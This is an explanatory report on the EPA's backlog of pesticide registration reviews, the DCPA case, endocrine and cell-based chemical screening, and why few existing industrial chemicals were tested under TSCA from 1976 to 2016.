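Re-registration was supposed to bring old products up to date once. Because science and standards keep changing, Congress also required EPA to review every pesticide at least once every 15 years. EPA groups related active ingredients into cases, and the first deadline for the 726 cases registered before October 2007 was October 1, 2022.

By that date, EPA had issued final decisions on 151 cases and interim decisions on another 431, according to National Law Review. EPA issues an interim decision when it still has analysis to finish, usually of endangered species or effects on hormones, but the decision can impose new restrictions immediately. Congress moved the deadline to October 1, 2026. EPA (2023) blamed the delay on work during the Covid pandemic, late data from companies, lawsuits and the complexity of the remaining pesticides.

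EPA made few decisions in the four extra years. By April 2023, it had issued an interim or final decision on 77 percent of the 789 cases then due, or roughly 608. By the end of September 2025, the list had grown to 799 cases and EPA had decided 639. It had decided about 30 cases in two and a half years and had twelve months left to decide the other 160.

The number of final decisions barely increased. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026) put it at roughly 150 of the original 726 cases in April 2026, about the same as in 2022. The center campaigns for tighter pesticide rules and its figure is rounded, but an October 2026 commentary in National Law Review also concluded that EPA had completed few reviews and would need another extension. So when the deadline passed, EPA had probably made provisional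 decisions in at least four-fifths of the cases and final decisions in about one-fifth.

Missing the deadline did not take any products off the market. EPA had confirmed in 2022 that pesticides without a finished review could remain on sale, and FIFRA still requires the agency to use its ordinary cancellation procedure to remove one. A draft of the 2026 farm bill would move the deadline again, to October 1, 2031. The House removed legal protections for pesticide manufacturers from its farm bill, then passed it 224 to 200 on April 30 (Heller, 2026, *Pesticide debate follows farm bill to the Senate*). In October it was still unclear whether Congress would approve an extension.

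### The hardest cases come last

EPA has tended to finish the easy reviews first. According to the Center for Biological Diversity, most of the final decisions concern antimicrobials and products with low toxicity or little use, such as mosquito repellents. On September 28, 2026, three days before the deadline, EPA issued a final decision on 4-CPA, a chemical that keeps the roots of mung bean sprouts short. Growers use it only indoors, and EPA found no risks of concern.

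National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reported that glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, was still under review. Farmers have used the herbicide paraquat since the 1960s. But it was only in November 2025 that EPA ordered the manufacturers to supply more data on whether it evaporates from treated fields, according to a presentation by the director of the agency's pesticide office (Messina (2026), in *AAPCO Meeting*).

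The order may have an innocent explanation, since a chemical with little exposure and no worrying results takes less time to assess. EPA describes many of the 160 remaining cases as scientifically complex. But this order delays re-review longest for the pesticides that most need it.

The wait matters because reviews usually lead EPA to require measures to reduce risk. By September 2025, EPA's division for conventional pesticides had decided 394 cases and required such measures in 357. Companies had fully put the measures into effect in only 77 of those cases. In an earlier count, EPA put the share requiring measures lower, at 70 percent of conventional pesticides with a decision, and reported that it had cancelled some or all uses in 120 cases.

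A funding shortfall explains part of the delay. Congress gave the pesticide program about $138 million for fiscal 2025, $28 million less than the minimum set in the fee law. The Center for Biological Diversity says the program's staff fell from more than 900 in 2004 to 520 in 2026. Companies also delay reviews. EPA's *Upcoming Registration Review Actions* leaves several cases off the schedule because the agency does not know when it will receive the data.

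CropLife America's *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026), from the main pesticide trade group, asks Congress for more time. In a letter to Congress published by the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), environmental groups accept that most active ingredients will need an extension. They want Congress to grant it one year at a time, provided that EPA finishes at least 100 ingredients a year and gets at least $400 million to do it. They argue that EPA acts only when it faces a real deadline. The 2022 deadline is poor evidence for this because it passed without consequences for anyone. The conditions on staff and funding look more likely to help than the choice of date.

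### DCPA

Farmers used the herbicide DCPA, sold as Dacthal, on broccoli, cabbage and onions. It went on the market in 1958, and EPA found it eligible for re-registration in 1998. In January 2013, as part of the 15-year review, the agency ordered DCPA's manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies. One was a comparative thyroid assay, which measures hormone levels in pregnant rats, their fetuses and their newborn pups. A fetus needs thyroid hormone for its brain to develop, and older studies of adult animals would not have shown whether DCPA disrupted the fetus's supply.

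AMVAC did not submit the thyroid study until August 2022, more than nine years later. In April of that year, EPA had given notice that it intended to suspend the product for lack of data. The study showed that DCPA reduced thyroid hormones in fetuses at doses too low to affect their mothers.

In its May 2023 assessment, EPA estimated that pregnant women who handled the product could receive four to twenty times the dose that was safe for the fetus, even with protective equipment. Under the label, workers had to stay out of a treated field for 12 hours, but EPA calculated that for many crops and tasks the field stayed unsafe for 25 days or more.

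EPA suspended DCPA in August 2023 because other required studies were still missing, then lifted the suspension in November when AMVAC supplied enough data. This put the herbicide back on sale even though EPA had already found it dangerous. On August 6, 2024, EPA issued an emergency suspension, which takes effect without the usual hearing, for the first time in almost 40 years. AMVAC then gave up its remaining registrations, and EPA closed the review in August 2025 because none were left, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Closes Pesticide Cases Involving Jojoba Oil and Calcium Lactate* (2025).

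EPA had the legal power throughout to demand the study and to suspend the product if AMVAC didn't deliver it. Under the 1976 chemicals law, getting the study would have been much harder. But AMVAC could keep selling DCPA while the study was late, and EPA had to start a legal proceeding to stop sales. A rule that automatically suspended sales when a study was overdue would give companies a reason to deliver on time rather than delay. It would also punish companies for delays that were not their fault, such as when EPA and the laboratory disagree about how to run a new kind of test.

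### The endocrine screening program

The pesticide DCPA interferes with hormones. In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to screen all pesticides for such effects, and to begin within three years. Many older studies had not been designed to look for them.

EPA planned two tiers of testing. The first has 11 fairly short tests, some in cells and some in animals, which show whether a chemical interacts with the estrogen, androgen or thyroid systems. The second uses longer animal studies to find out whether the interaction does harm, and at what dose. Developing and validating the first tier took more than a decade, and EPA did not send companies its first test orders, covering 67 chemicals, until October 2009.

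In 2015 EPA reported results for 52 of them. It found no evidence of interaction for 20. Another 14 showed some sign of it, but EPA thought it already had enough information to rule out a risk. The other 18 might need second-tier tests, but in 2021 EPA's inspector general found that the agency still had not ordered them. By comparison, the 15-year review covers more than 1,100 active ingredients.

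EPA has since stopped running the program largely separately. Messina told state pesticide officials in March 2026 that the agency was including endocrine decisions, and the data requests they require, in its ordinary pesticide decisions. This could save effort, because modern rat reproduction studies already measure some of the same effects. But it also ties endocrine screening to a review process that is years behind. EPA completed its endocrine obligations for 4-CPA in September 2026. National Law Review called this uncommon for a final decision and attributed it to the chemical's low exposure and lack of identified risks.

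## How can the riskiest chemicals be found before they are tested?

Unlike pesticide makers, the makers of the roughly 60,000 industrial chemicals already in use did not have to submit studies to EPA, so someone had to choose the few chemicals worth the cost of testing. Congress gave this job to the Interagency Testing Committee, which had one member from each of eight federal bodies, including EPA, the National Cancer Institute and the Department of Commerce.

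TSCA requires the committee to consider how much of a chemical is made, how much escapes into the environment, and how many people are exposed to it and for how long. The committee must also consider whether the chemical resembles known poisons, what data already exist, whether a test would produce useful results, and whether laboratories have the capacity to run it. It gives priority to chemicals known or suspected to cause cancer, gene mutations or birth defects.

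When the committee "designates" a chemical, EPA has 12 months to start writing a rule that requires tests or to publish its reasons for not doing so. The committee can list no more than 50 designated chemicals at once, though it can recommend others without a deadline. Morone and Woodhouse saw the limit as a way to force action without swamping EPA. The limit also made the choice of chemicals very important, because at 50 a year EPA would need 1,200 years to get through 60,000.

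### From several thousand chemicals to a few dozen files

In 1977 the committee started with about 3,650 chemicals and groups of chemicals, according to the court opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Costle* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1980). Earlier reviews had picked these out because they were possibly harmful, or because they were made in large amounts and likely to reach people or the environment. The committee cut the list to about 330, asked for public comments, and scored the remaining chemicals. It designated ten that October and eight more the following April.

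Later rounds began with a computer search of scientific articles on toxicity, which produced a working list of several thousand chemicals. The committee scored these on production volume and its other criteria, and staff looked closely at the highest scorers. Members then received a dossier of 10 to 50 pages on each of about 60 chemicals a year and chose those with both high exposure and probable high toxicity. By 1986 the committee had considered nearly 4,000 chemicals, reviewed about 500 in detail, and named more than 100 chemicals or classes for testing.

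The committee did all this on about $400,000 a year. Its members had demanding jobs at their own agencies and met for one day every two weeks. In 1990 GAO complained that poor attendance had left the committee without crucial data.

### What EPA did with the recommendations

EPA responded to the first list of ten chemicals a few days late, with a notice of about one page plus an appendix. It had not managed to evaluate the chemicals, so it proposed no tests, and it then removed all ten from the priority list. It did the same with the next eight chemicals.

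The Natural Resources Defense Council sued. EPA argued that the 12-month deadline required only a progress report, and blamed a shortage of money and trained staff. When the judge asked whether the agency had requested more money from Congress, its lawyer could offer no evidence that it had. In February 1980 the court ruled that EPA's reasons were inadequate, and in January 1981 it ordered the agency to begin writing test rules (Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1981)). By mid-1980, EPA had proposed responses for only four of the 33 chemicals whose deadlines had passed.

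By late 1983, EPA had given some answer on each chemical. Morone and Woodhouse's statement that the agency had caught up by then is true only in that sense. In several cases, the answer was a voluntary testing program negotiated with the manufacturers. Judge Duffy (1984), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, ruled that such programs could not replace test rules. He noted that the committee had designated 73 chemicals by then and that EPA had completed no test rules. The law made test rules slow to write, and EPA's *What is the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee (ITC)?* says that the agency met the deadline only "in rare instances."

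GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990) found that EPA and the committee had identified less than 1 percent of the chemicals in use as candidates for testing, and that EPA had complete test data on six. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) reported that EPA had required tests on 161 chemicals, 76 of them on the committee's recommendation, and had complete results for 22.

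The few results that came back suggest the choices were reasonably good. GAO's follow-up, also titled *Toxic Substances* (1991), covers 16 chemicals whose results EPA had reviewed. Seven had negative results. EPA referred four to other agencies or offices for possible regulation, and it dropped another because exposure was low, although the chemical might be harmful. The remaining four needed more testing. So at least five of the 16 (31 percent) gave some cause for concern, compared with estimates of 5 to 20 percent for new chemicals in general. Sixteen chemicals are too few to prove much, and sources other than the committee had also nominated chemicals for testing.

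By its own count, the Interagency Testing Committee had recommended about 4,500 chemicals for testing or information reporting by its 57th report, in January 2006, and had deferred about 39,500. Few of the recommendations led to new tests. By 2004, EPA had issued test rules for only about 120 chemicals and had formally decided not to test another 250 (Bergeson, Campbell and Hutton, 2005, *TSCA—Chemical Testing Issues*).

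Information reporting may have been more useful. When the committee added a chemical to its list, EPA could quickly require companies to hand over unpublished studies. The committee obtained and reviewed about 10,200 studies this way, without requiring any new experiments.

The committee still exists but has done little for years. EPA's *Interagency Testing Committee (ITC) Reports* lists only one report after January 2014, and the last meeting it lists was in October 2022. In that one report, EPA's *Seventy-Fourth Report of the TSCA Interagency Testing Committee* (2021), the committee added 39 chemicals to its list. EPA had already ranked 15 of them as high priorities under the formal procedure Congress created in 2016.

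### Counting the people exposed

Two of the chemicals that EPA had tested by 1991 caused birth defects. One, used mainly to make nylon, reached an estimated 839,000 workers, while the other, used mainly in oil-based paints, reached about 400.

For most chemicals, though, the committee had very poor estimates of exposure. In the mid-1980s its only nearly comprehensive source was a 1972 survey of 5,000 workplaces. The survey often inferred exposure from the type of product in use. Many degreasing solvents contain chlorobenzene, for example, so the survey counted every employee at a workplace that used such solvents as exposed to chlorobenzene. EPA later concluded that this method had exaggerated exposures by up to 1,000 percent.

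An exposure estimate that is 1,000 percent too high can easily change a chemical's ranking. A chemical that reaches 100 workers would appear to reach 1,100. In 1993 EPA decided that exposure of 1,000 workers was "substantial" enough to help justify a test rule.

The survey also left out everyone exposed at home or through the environment, and EPA had no other source for those figures. EPA's Inventory did not track current production. An EPA official told Morone and Woodhouse that exposure was the "weakest part of our analysis—across the board." In 1990, GAO recommended that EPA use its legal powers to collect the data the committee needed. EPA agreed, but its exposure data were still not complete enough, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), a page that tracks the recommendations.

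### Testing chemicals by category

The committee had so many chemicals to cover that it hoped to save time by recommending whole classes for testing. If 50 chemicals behave alike, a laboratory can test two or three and apply the results to the rest.

It is hard to know which chemicals behave alike. One of the committee's early recommendations was for dyes based on benzidine. EPA found about 500 such dyes, which companies mixed and sold under 25,000 trade names. They differed too much in structure, production volume and likely exposure for EPA to treat them as one group. The same thing happened with the alkyltins, a group of compounds that contain tin, and the committee went back to recommending mostly individual chemicals.

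Writing a rule for even a small class of chemicals could be difficult. The committee designated the fluoroalkenes, a class of six chemicals, in November 1980. A year later EPA said that a rule for a category raised more issues, and more complex ones, than a rule for one chemical, and would take longer. In June 1984 the agency dropped the rule and accepted a voluntary program covering four of the six.

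The problem came up again with organohalogen flame retardants, which manufacturers add to furniture foam, textiles and plastics. In 2015, consumer groups, doctors and firefighters petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban them as a class from several kinds of household product. A National Academies committee concluded in 2019 that they were not a single class, and divided the 161 it identified into 14 subclasses by structure, physical properties and predicted biological activity. Many of the 161 had little or no safety data, so scientists had to sort them largely by the same predictions that tests are supposed to check.

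In its National PFAS Testing Strategy, published in October 2021, EPA sorted about 6,500 PFAS into some 70 categories before ordering any tests, using their structures, their properties and any existing toxicity data. It then picked 24 categories that lacked data and had a manufacturer it could order to test a representative chemical. The first order, in June 2022, covered an ingredient of firefighting foam, and EPA expected the results to help it understand more than 500 similar PFAS.

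This plan is better than the one for the dyes, but testing one member of a category doesn't show whether the others behave the same way. EPA would have to test at least one more member, preferably one that looked quite different from the first, to check whether the category was sound.

EPA had issued five test orders under its PFAS strategy by October 2024. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the agency had issued no test order for any chemical since then, and was unlikely to do so until it had reviewed existing company studies now due in May 2027. The strategy has failed so far mostly because EPA has hardly carried it out, and it is too early to say whether the categories work.

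### What a cheap screen can do

Suppose 500 of 10,000 untested chemicals are dangerous, and EPA can obtain 200 full tests a year. If it picks chemicals at random, 5 percent of those it tests will be dangerous, so it will find 10 a year and need 50 years to find them all.

Now suppose that EPA first puts all 10,000 through a cheap screen, which catches 80 percent of the dangerous chemicals and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others:

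Dangerous chemicals flagged: 0.80 × 500 = 400

Harmless chemicals flagged: 0.15 × 9,500 = 1,425

Share of flagged chemicals that are dangerous: 400 ÷ 1,825 = 22 percent

By testing only the chemicals that the screen flags, EPA finds about 44 dangerous ones a year, more than four times as many as before, and finishes in about nine years. But it never tests the 100 dangerous chemicals that the screen misses.

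The result depends on how accurate the screen is:

| Screen | Chemicals flagged | Dangerous ones found per year | Years to test all flagged | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random testing) | – | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 15% | 1,825 | 44 | 9 | 100 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 875 | 91 | 4 | 100 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 40% | 4,200 | 19 | 21 | 100 |
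| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 80% | 8,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly flags 15% | 1,625 | 25 | 8 | 300 |
| Catches 32%, wrongly flags 4% | 500 | 64 | 2.5 | 339 |

A screen that flags the same share of harmless chemicals as of dangerous ones is no better than picking at random, however many dangerous chemicals it catches. The gain also shrinks if dangerous chemicals are common. If 3,000 of the 10,000 were dangerous, random testing would find 60 a year and the original screen would find about 139, slightly more than double.

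The last row of the table uses EPA's record at predicting skin allergies in the 1993 joint study. A screen with that record finds more dangerous chemicals per year than the original screen, but it still misses two-thirds of the dangerous chemicals. An agency that judged its screen only by the share of flagged chemicals that turned out to be harmful would think it was doing very well.

A screen that misses many dangerous chemicals could be worse than none if people start to treat the chemicals that pass it as safe. It does no harm if those chemicals just wait to be tested, because nobody was going to test them soon anyway.

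Even a fairly expensive screen can save money. Random testing would take 8,000 full tests to find 400 dangerous chemicals, while the original screen finds them with 1,825. Screening all 10,000 chemicals therefore saves money if it costs less than the 6,175 full tests it avoids, or about 62 percent of the price of a full test per chemical, and modern screens cost far less than that.

### ToxCast and Tox21

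Since the mid-2000s, EPA has been trying to build a screen for the riskiest chemicals using robots, cell cultures and computer models. It runs one program, ToxCast, itself and another, Tox21, with other agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration. By 2014, Tox21's largest dataset covered about 8,200 chemicals. Richard Judson of EPA's computational toxicology center explained the approach in the Institute of Medicine's *Identifying and Reducing Environmental Health Risks of Chemicals in Our Society* (2014).

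Toxic chemicals generally do harm by disrupting a biological pathway, a chain of events that starts with a molecule in a cell and can end with damage to an organ or an embryo. Laboratories expose proteins, cells or tiny zebrafish to thousands of chemicals and record which pathways respond. EPA could buy much of the technology because drug companies had already developed it.

Researchers then have to work out what a cell's response in a dish means for a person. At first, many groups looked for statistical patterns linking the cell results to earlier animal results. Judson said this didn't work very well because there were too few data to find reliable relationships. His group had more success when it started from known biology. For example, an embryo needs a signal called VEGF to grow blood vessels, and disrupting it can cause certain birth defects. Researchers can search the database for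 chemicals that interfere with VEGF and select them for further tests.

They also need to know how large a dose would cause the effect. Laboratory tests measure how quickly liver cells remove the chemical and how much of it binds to proteins in the blood. A computer model uses these results to estimate the concentration in the blood from a given daily dose. If 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day produces a steady concentration of 2 units, and cells respond at 10 units, the dose of concern is 5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If people take in only a millionth of that, the chemical can be tested later.

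Judson put the cost of this estimate at perhaps $1,000 for one pathway, while EPA's standard endocrine screen cost about $1 million per chemical. The world's laboratories could run that screen on only 50 to 100 chemicals a year. Screening 5,000 would have cost $5 billion and taken 50 to 100 years.

### How well do the new methods work?

The National Research Council's *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) rated predictions from chemical structure as "only modest" for short-term effects and poor for long-term ones.

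Judson said that in a couple of cases, the dose estimated by the newer methods came within about a factor of ten of the result from animal studies. He acknowledged that some scientists thought ToxCast had failed. He thought the results were good enough to decide what to test next, though EPA would not use them to ban a chemical or declare one safe.

Later work mostly supports this limited claim. In 2015 the EPA accepted a ToxCast model of estrogen activity as a substitute for three of the 11 tests in the first tier of its endocrine program. Estrogen is a favorable case because biologists know which receptor to look at, which isn't true of most kinds of organ damage.

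In 2020, Katie Paul Friedman and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate of In Vivo Adverse Effect Levels and in Risk-Based Prioritization*, which used cell-based and animal results for 448 chemicals. For 89 percent of them, the dose estimated from cells was lower than the dose at which animals began to show effects, typically by a factor of about 100. Cell tests are therefore usually more likely to overstate a chemical's danger than to miss it, which is preferable in a screen. But a margin that wide can also put many fairly harmless chemicals on the list for early testing, and for about one chemical in ten the cell-based estimate was not low enough.

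TSCA requires EPA to keep a list of approved methods that avoid new tests on vertebrate animals, and in June 2026 the agency added 13 methods. These should make some tests cheaper and quicker, but they can't necessarily predict cancer or other diseases that develop slowly. Companies have also had little reason to use them on existing chemicals, because EPA hasn't been issuing test orders.

### Do well-studied chemicals crowd out the rest?

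A search of scientific articles can find only chemicals that someone has written about. The committee's first list of 3,650 chemicals came from earlier reviews, and its later lists came from the toxicity literature. One might therefore expect the committee to keep recommending more research on chemicals that scientists already suspected, and to give unstudied chemicals low scores because there was no research on them.

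This objection is only partly right. Some chemicals got onto the 1977 list because of high production and likely exposure, not evidence of harm. In 2021 the committee added 24 flame retardants with little or no safety data because the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for them, which suggests that a chemical without data can get attention if an agency has a use for the test results.

Existing suspicion also helps in deciding which chemicals to test first. If evidence suggests that one chemical causes birth defects and there is no evidence at all on another, it makes sense to start with the first. This becomes a problem when the unknown chemical is never tested. GAO noted in 1990 that neither EPA nor the committee had produced a list of chemicals that did not need testing, so there was no way to tell which chemicals had been judged harmless and which had never been reviewed. The 39,500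 deferrals that the committee later reported don't resolve this, because deferring a chemical is not the same as finding it safe.

Cell-based screening reduces the bias because every chemical goes through the same tests. Some bias remains because researchers choose tests that cover pathways they already know about, so the tests will miss a chemical that does harm in an unfamiliar way. Canada took a more direct approach and sorted its whole inventory, including chemicals with few data.

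Another option is to look for chemicals in people and drinking water. Gina Solomon of California's environmental agency described two cases at the same workshop as Judson. After Swedish scientists found flame retardants called PBDEs in breast milk, a California laboratory looked for them in breast tissue from women around San Francisco Bay. The levels were 40 times as high as in Sweden, and California banned some PBDEs the next year. Perchlorate became a priority after 1997, when a more sensitive test found it in the drinking water of Rancho Cordova, a town near a toxic waste site. Such monitoring reveals exposures that don't show up in production figures, but only after people have been exposed. Laboratories also have to know what to look for, which the California laboratory knew from the Swedish finding.

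EPA could also reserve some tests for randomly chosen chemicals that the screen did not flag. In the worked example, using 20 of the 200 annual tests this way would mean finding about 40 dangerous chemicals a year instead of about 44. After ten years, EPA would have tested 200 unflagged chemicals. It should find two or three dangerous ones if the screen really catches 80 percent of dangerous chemicals, and about seven if it catches only 40 percent.

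## Why were so few existing chemicals tested from 1976 to 2016?

About 62,000 industrial chemicals were on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and Congress let all of them stay there without being reviewed. By 2005 EPA had required companies to test fewer than 200 of them, according to GAO, and its own staff had reviewed roughly 2 percent.

The 1976 Act required EPA to review new chemicals on a timetable, but set no general duty or timetable for reviewing existing ones. The main exception was the short list of chemicals designated by the Interagency Testing Committee. An understaffed office will usually do the work with a deadline first, and EPA tended to look at an existing chemical only after a company or a member of the public reported that it might be dangerous.

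The exemption also favored old products over new ones. A company with a safer substitute for an untested solvent had to send EPA a notice and risk an order restricting the substitute, while the maker of the old solvent did not have to do anything.

The 62,000 figure probably overstates how many chemicals were still in commerce, because EPA had no procedure for removing a chemical from the Inventory when companies stopped making it. Lynn Goldman, who ran EPA's toxics program in the 1990s, told the Institute of Medicine workshop that between 25,000 and 84,000 chemicals were in commerce. Even by the lower estimate, which came from a trade association, 200 chemicals would be less than 1 percent of the total.

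### Evidence before tests

To make companies test an existing chemical, EPA had to write a regulation called a test rule. It first had to find all of the following:

- The existing data were not enough to determine or predict the chemical's effects.
- Testing was necessary to produce the missing data.
- Either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or companies made it in substantial quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment.

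Before it could require tests, EPA had to show either that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk or that people were substantially exposed to it, and this requirement caused most of the trouble. To show a possible risk, EPA needed some evidence of toxicity, which the tests were supposed to supply. To show exposure, it needed to know how many people came into contact with the chemical, by what route and for how long. EPA had to estimate most of this because it could not afford to monitor thousands of chemicals in homes and workplaces.

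Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997), in the Environmental Defense Fund report *Toxic Ignorance*, called this a "Catch-22". They added that EPA had to justify each test separately, as well as each chemical. In its rule for one solvent, 1,3-dichlorobenzene, EPA invited companies to supply data on how the solvent breaks down in the environment, but did nothing about the complete lack of data on whether it harms reproduction or fetuses.

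EPA could require testing without proof that a chemical was harmful. It could point to the chemical's resemblance to a known poison, or rely on production and exposure without any evidence of toxicity. In 1988, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on the Chemical Manufacturers Association's challenge to a test rule. It held that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people were exposed to the chemical at a level toxic enough to pose an unreasonable risk.

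But EPA had to support even a suspicion with "substantial evidence", and two other appeals courts noted at about the same time that this was a stricter standard than federal agencies normally have to meet. In 1990 a court reviewing the test rule for cumene, a chemical used to make plastics, told EPA to explain what it meant by "substantial" exposure. EPA did not publish its thresholds until 1993, 17 years after Congress passed the Act.

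EPA officials told GAO that a test rule took two to ten years to finish. *The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* (Krimsky, 2017) cites a later GAO estimate of about five years for the rule and another two to two and a half for companies to produce the data. So if EPA picked a chemical for testing in 1990, it might have had results around 1997, and it would then have needed a separate proceeding to restrict the chemical.

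The Act also gave companies little reason to test voluntarily. A company that learned its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell EPA immediately, but it generally had no duty to report a test that found nothing wrong. Testing could therefore harm a company's interests and rarely helped them. Unreported negative results would have let EPA rule out some chemicals as concerns and improve its predictions for similar ones.

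### Consent agreements

After Judge Duffy ruled in 1984 that voluntary testing programs could not replace test rules, EPA looked for a compromise between the two. In 1986 it introduced enforceable consent agreements, in which a company signs a binding promise to carry out particular tests. EPA did not have to make the findings on risk or exposure, and testing usually began within a year.

By 2005 EPA had used these agreements for only about 60 chemicals. They depended on companies being willing to negotiate and generally bound only those that signed. Their legal basis was also somewhat uncertain because Congress had never explicitly authorized them. In a legal memorandum, EPA concluded that the courts would uphold them but conceded that "the matter is not free from doubt".

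### Three surveys of the missing data

Three surveys tried to measure what was known about chemicals in use: the National Research Council's *Toxicity Testing* (1984), *Toxic Ignorance*, and a count that EPA made in 1998. The figures below are for chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts over 1 million pounds a year.

| Survey | Chemicals examined | Standard | Share falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
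| National Research Council, 1984 | Random sample | "Minimal toxicity information" | 78% |
| Roe and colleagues, 1997 | Random sample of 100 already under regulatory scrutiny | International screening set for human health | 71% |
| EPA, 1998 | All 2,863 | Six basic measures of toxicity and behavior in the environment | 93% |

The council also checked whether the best-documented substances had enough data for a full assessment. It drew a sample of 675 drugs, pesticides, food additives, cosmetic ingredients and industrial chemicals, then chose 100 that met a minimum standard of information. Forty of these were industrial chemicals, and none of the 40 had enough data for a complete assessment of health hazards, according to the report's closing chapter, *Summary and Conclusions* (National Academies Press).

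This is less damning than it sounds, because only about 18 percent of drugs and 10 percent of pesticides met the same standard. Still, drugs and pesticides had the longest history of compulsory testing, and they had the best data.

Roe and colleagues asked only whether anyone had done the basic screening tests that the United States and other industrial countries had agreed on in 1990. These tests cover poisoning from a single dose, harm from repeated doses, genetic damage, and effects on reproduction and development. The public record covered quick tests better than slow ones. More than 90 percent of the sampled chemicals had some test of short-term poisoning, but 63 percent had no cancer test and 53 percent had no test for effects on reproduction.

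The researchers chose chemicals that regulators had already singled out, so their figure of 71 percent probably understates the gap for high-volume chemicals as a whole. But they counted only public data, and companies may have had unpublished studies. Dow and DuPont agreed to check 17 of their own chemicals and disagreed with the overall verdict on two. Dow had unpublished studies of one, and DuPont knew of a published study of the other that the researchers had missed. A check of 17 chemicals from two large companies can't settle the matter, but unpublished data do not seem to account for most of the gap.

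The survey by Roe and colleagues can't really support their further claim that there had been "no significant improvement" since 1984. With a sample of 100, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 62 to 80 percent, and the two studies used different standards.

EPA checked every high-volume chemical on the list, so its count has no sampling error. It found data on all six measures for 7 percent of the chemicals, on only some of the measures for 50 percent, and on none for 43 percent, or about 1,200 chemicals. EPA officials told GAO that they had even less information on chemicals made in smaller amounts.

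### The High Production Volume Challenge

The Environmental Defense Fund pressured companies directly instead of relying on the law. In 1997 its executive director, Fred Krupp, asked the heads of the 100 largest American chemical manufacturers to complete basic screening tests by January 1, 2000. That December the group ran newspaper advertisements naming eleven companies that had agreed and six that had refused, according to its *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997).

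There was some reason to think publicity would work. Since the late 1980s, a disclosure law had required certain factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Their reported releases fell by 44 percent between 1988 and 1994, although the law itself set no limits.

EPA and the Chemical Manufacturers Association did their own studies of the missing data, confirmed the problem, and helped the Environmental Defense Fund design a national program. In late 1998, EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to "sponsor" about 2,800 chemicals and complete a basic set of data on each by 2004. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects* puts industry's cost estimate at $500 million to $700 million, which is roughly $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical.

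A sponsor first summarized the existing data and published a plan for filling the gaps. It could use older studies, predict a result from similar chemicals, or, as a last resort, run a new test. Limiting new tests saved money and laboratory animals, but a "complete" set of data could therefore include predictions, and EPA's own predictions had been weakest on general harm from repeated doses.

#### Was voluntary testing faster?

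Industry had a good case that the voluntary program was faster than test rules. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* said the program would finish in five years work previously expected to take 40. By 2005 companies had agreed to sponsor about 2,500 chemicals, while EPA had issued test rules for 185 in a quarter of a century. This comparison slightly overstates the voluntary program's advantage, because much of its data already existed and a test rule could require longer and harder studies. Even so, no one had collected basic information on nearly as many chemicals under the Act.

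In reply, the critics mainly pointed to the chemicals and decisions that the program left out. About 300 chemicals had no sponsor in 2005, and GAO reported that over 200 still had none in February 2009. EPA based the list on production in 1990, so companies may have stopped making some of these chemicals. But a company that expected bad results could also decline to take part.

EPA was supposed to use test rules to get these "orphans" tested. In 2000 it proposed a rule for 37 of them, which it still hadn't finished by mid-2005. Officials didn't know whether they could make the required findings for the rest. So the voluntary program worked where companies cooperated, but EPA still had to make these findings before it could force other companies to test.

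The program also did not cover chemicals that became high-volume products after 1990, although trade associations promised to extend it to some of them. Basic screening data could help EPA decide what to study next but might not be enough to justify a restriction. In 2005, a year after the data were due, EPA had not yet adopted a method for choosing which chemicals to review first.

A smaller voluntary program went more slowly. In 2000 EPA asked companies to assess the risks to children from 23 chemicals, and they agreed to sponsor 20. More than four years later they had submitted six assessments, and EPA expected the first stage to take another four or five years.

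The High Production Volume Challenge was worth doing, and the critics' points mostly support adding a legal requirement to it. A rule that applied automatically to any high-volume chemical without a sponsor would have kept the program's speed while preventing companies from refusing.

### Weighing the explanations

The statute seems to be the main reason so few chemicals were tested. EPA obtained data much faster when it did not have to make the statutory findings, as with consent agreements and the voluntary program. Pesticides are a better comparison because their makers had to supply studies, although EPA was slow to review them.

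Krimsky puts more weight on the cost of good data and of litigation. Both were obstacles, but they mattered so much partly because the 1976 Act didn't require anyone to pay for tests on an old industrial chemical until EPA had shown that the tests were necessary.

Money would have been a problem under any law. In 1994 EPA officials estimated that issuing a test rule cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000. Separate rules for each of 2,800 high-volume chemicals would have cost EPA roughly $190 million to $655 million. The higher figure is about what industry expected to pay for the voluntary program. EPA could have covered many chemicals in one rule, but it had little experience doing so.

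Test results also take a long time to review. The National Research Council needed thousands of hours over three years to judge the data on 100 substances, and the files took up two cubic meters. A law that forced companies to test everything would have produced more studies than EPA could review unless Congress also paid for more scientists. But under the old law, extra staff would have spent much of their time writing justifications for tests, so a bigger budget alone probably wouldn't have achieved much.

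Industry resistance slowed testing, mostly through openings in the statute. Companies could challenge each EPA finding in court, and some did. In 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association still insisted that there were "no fundamental flaws in TSCA". Its members later cooperated on high-volume chemicals, which suggests that they objected less to basic testing than to giving EPA more power over them, though the bad publicity of 1997 presumably helped change their minds.

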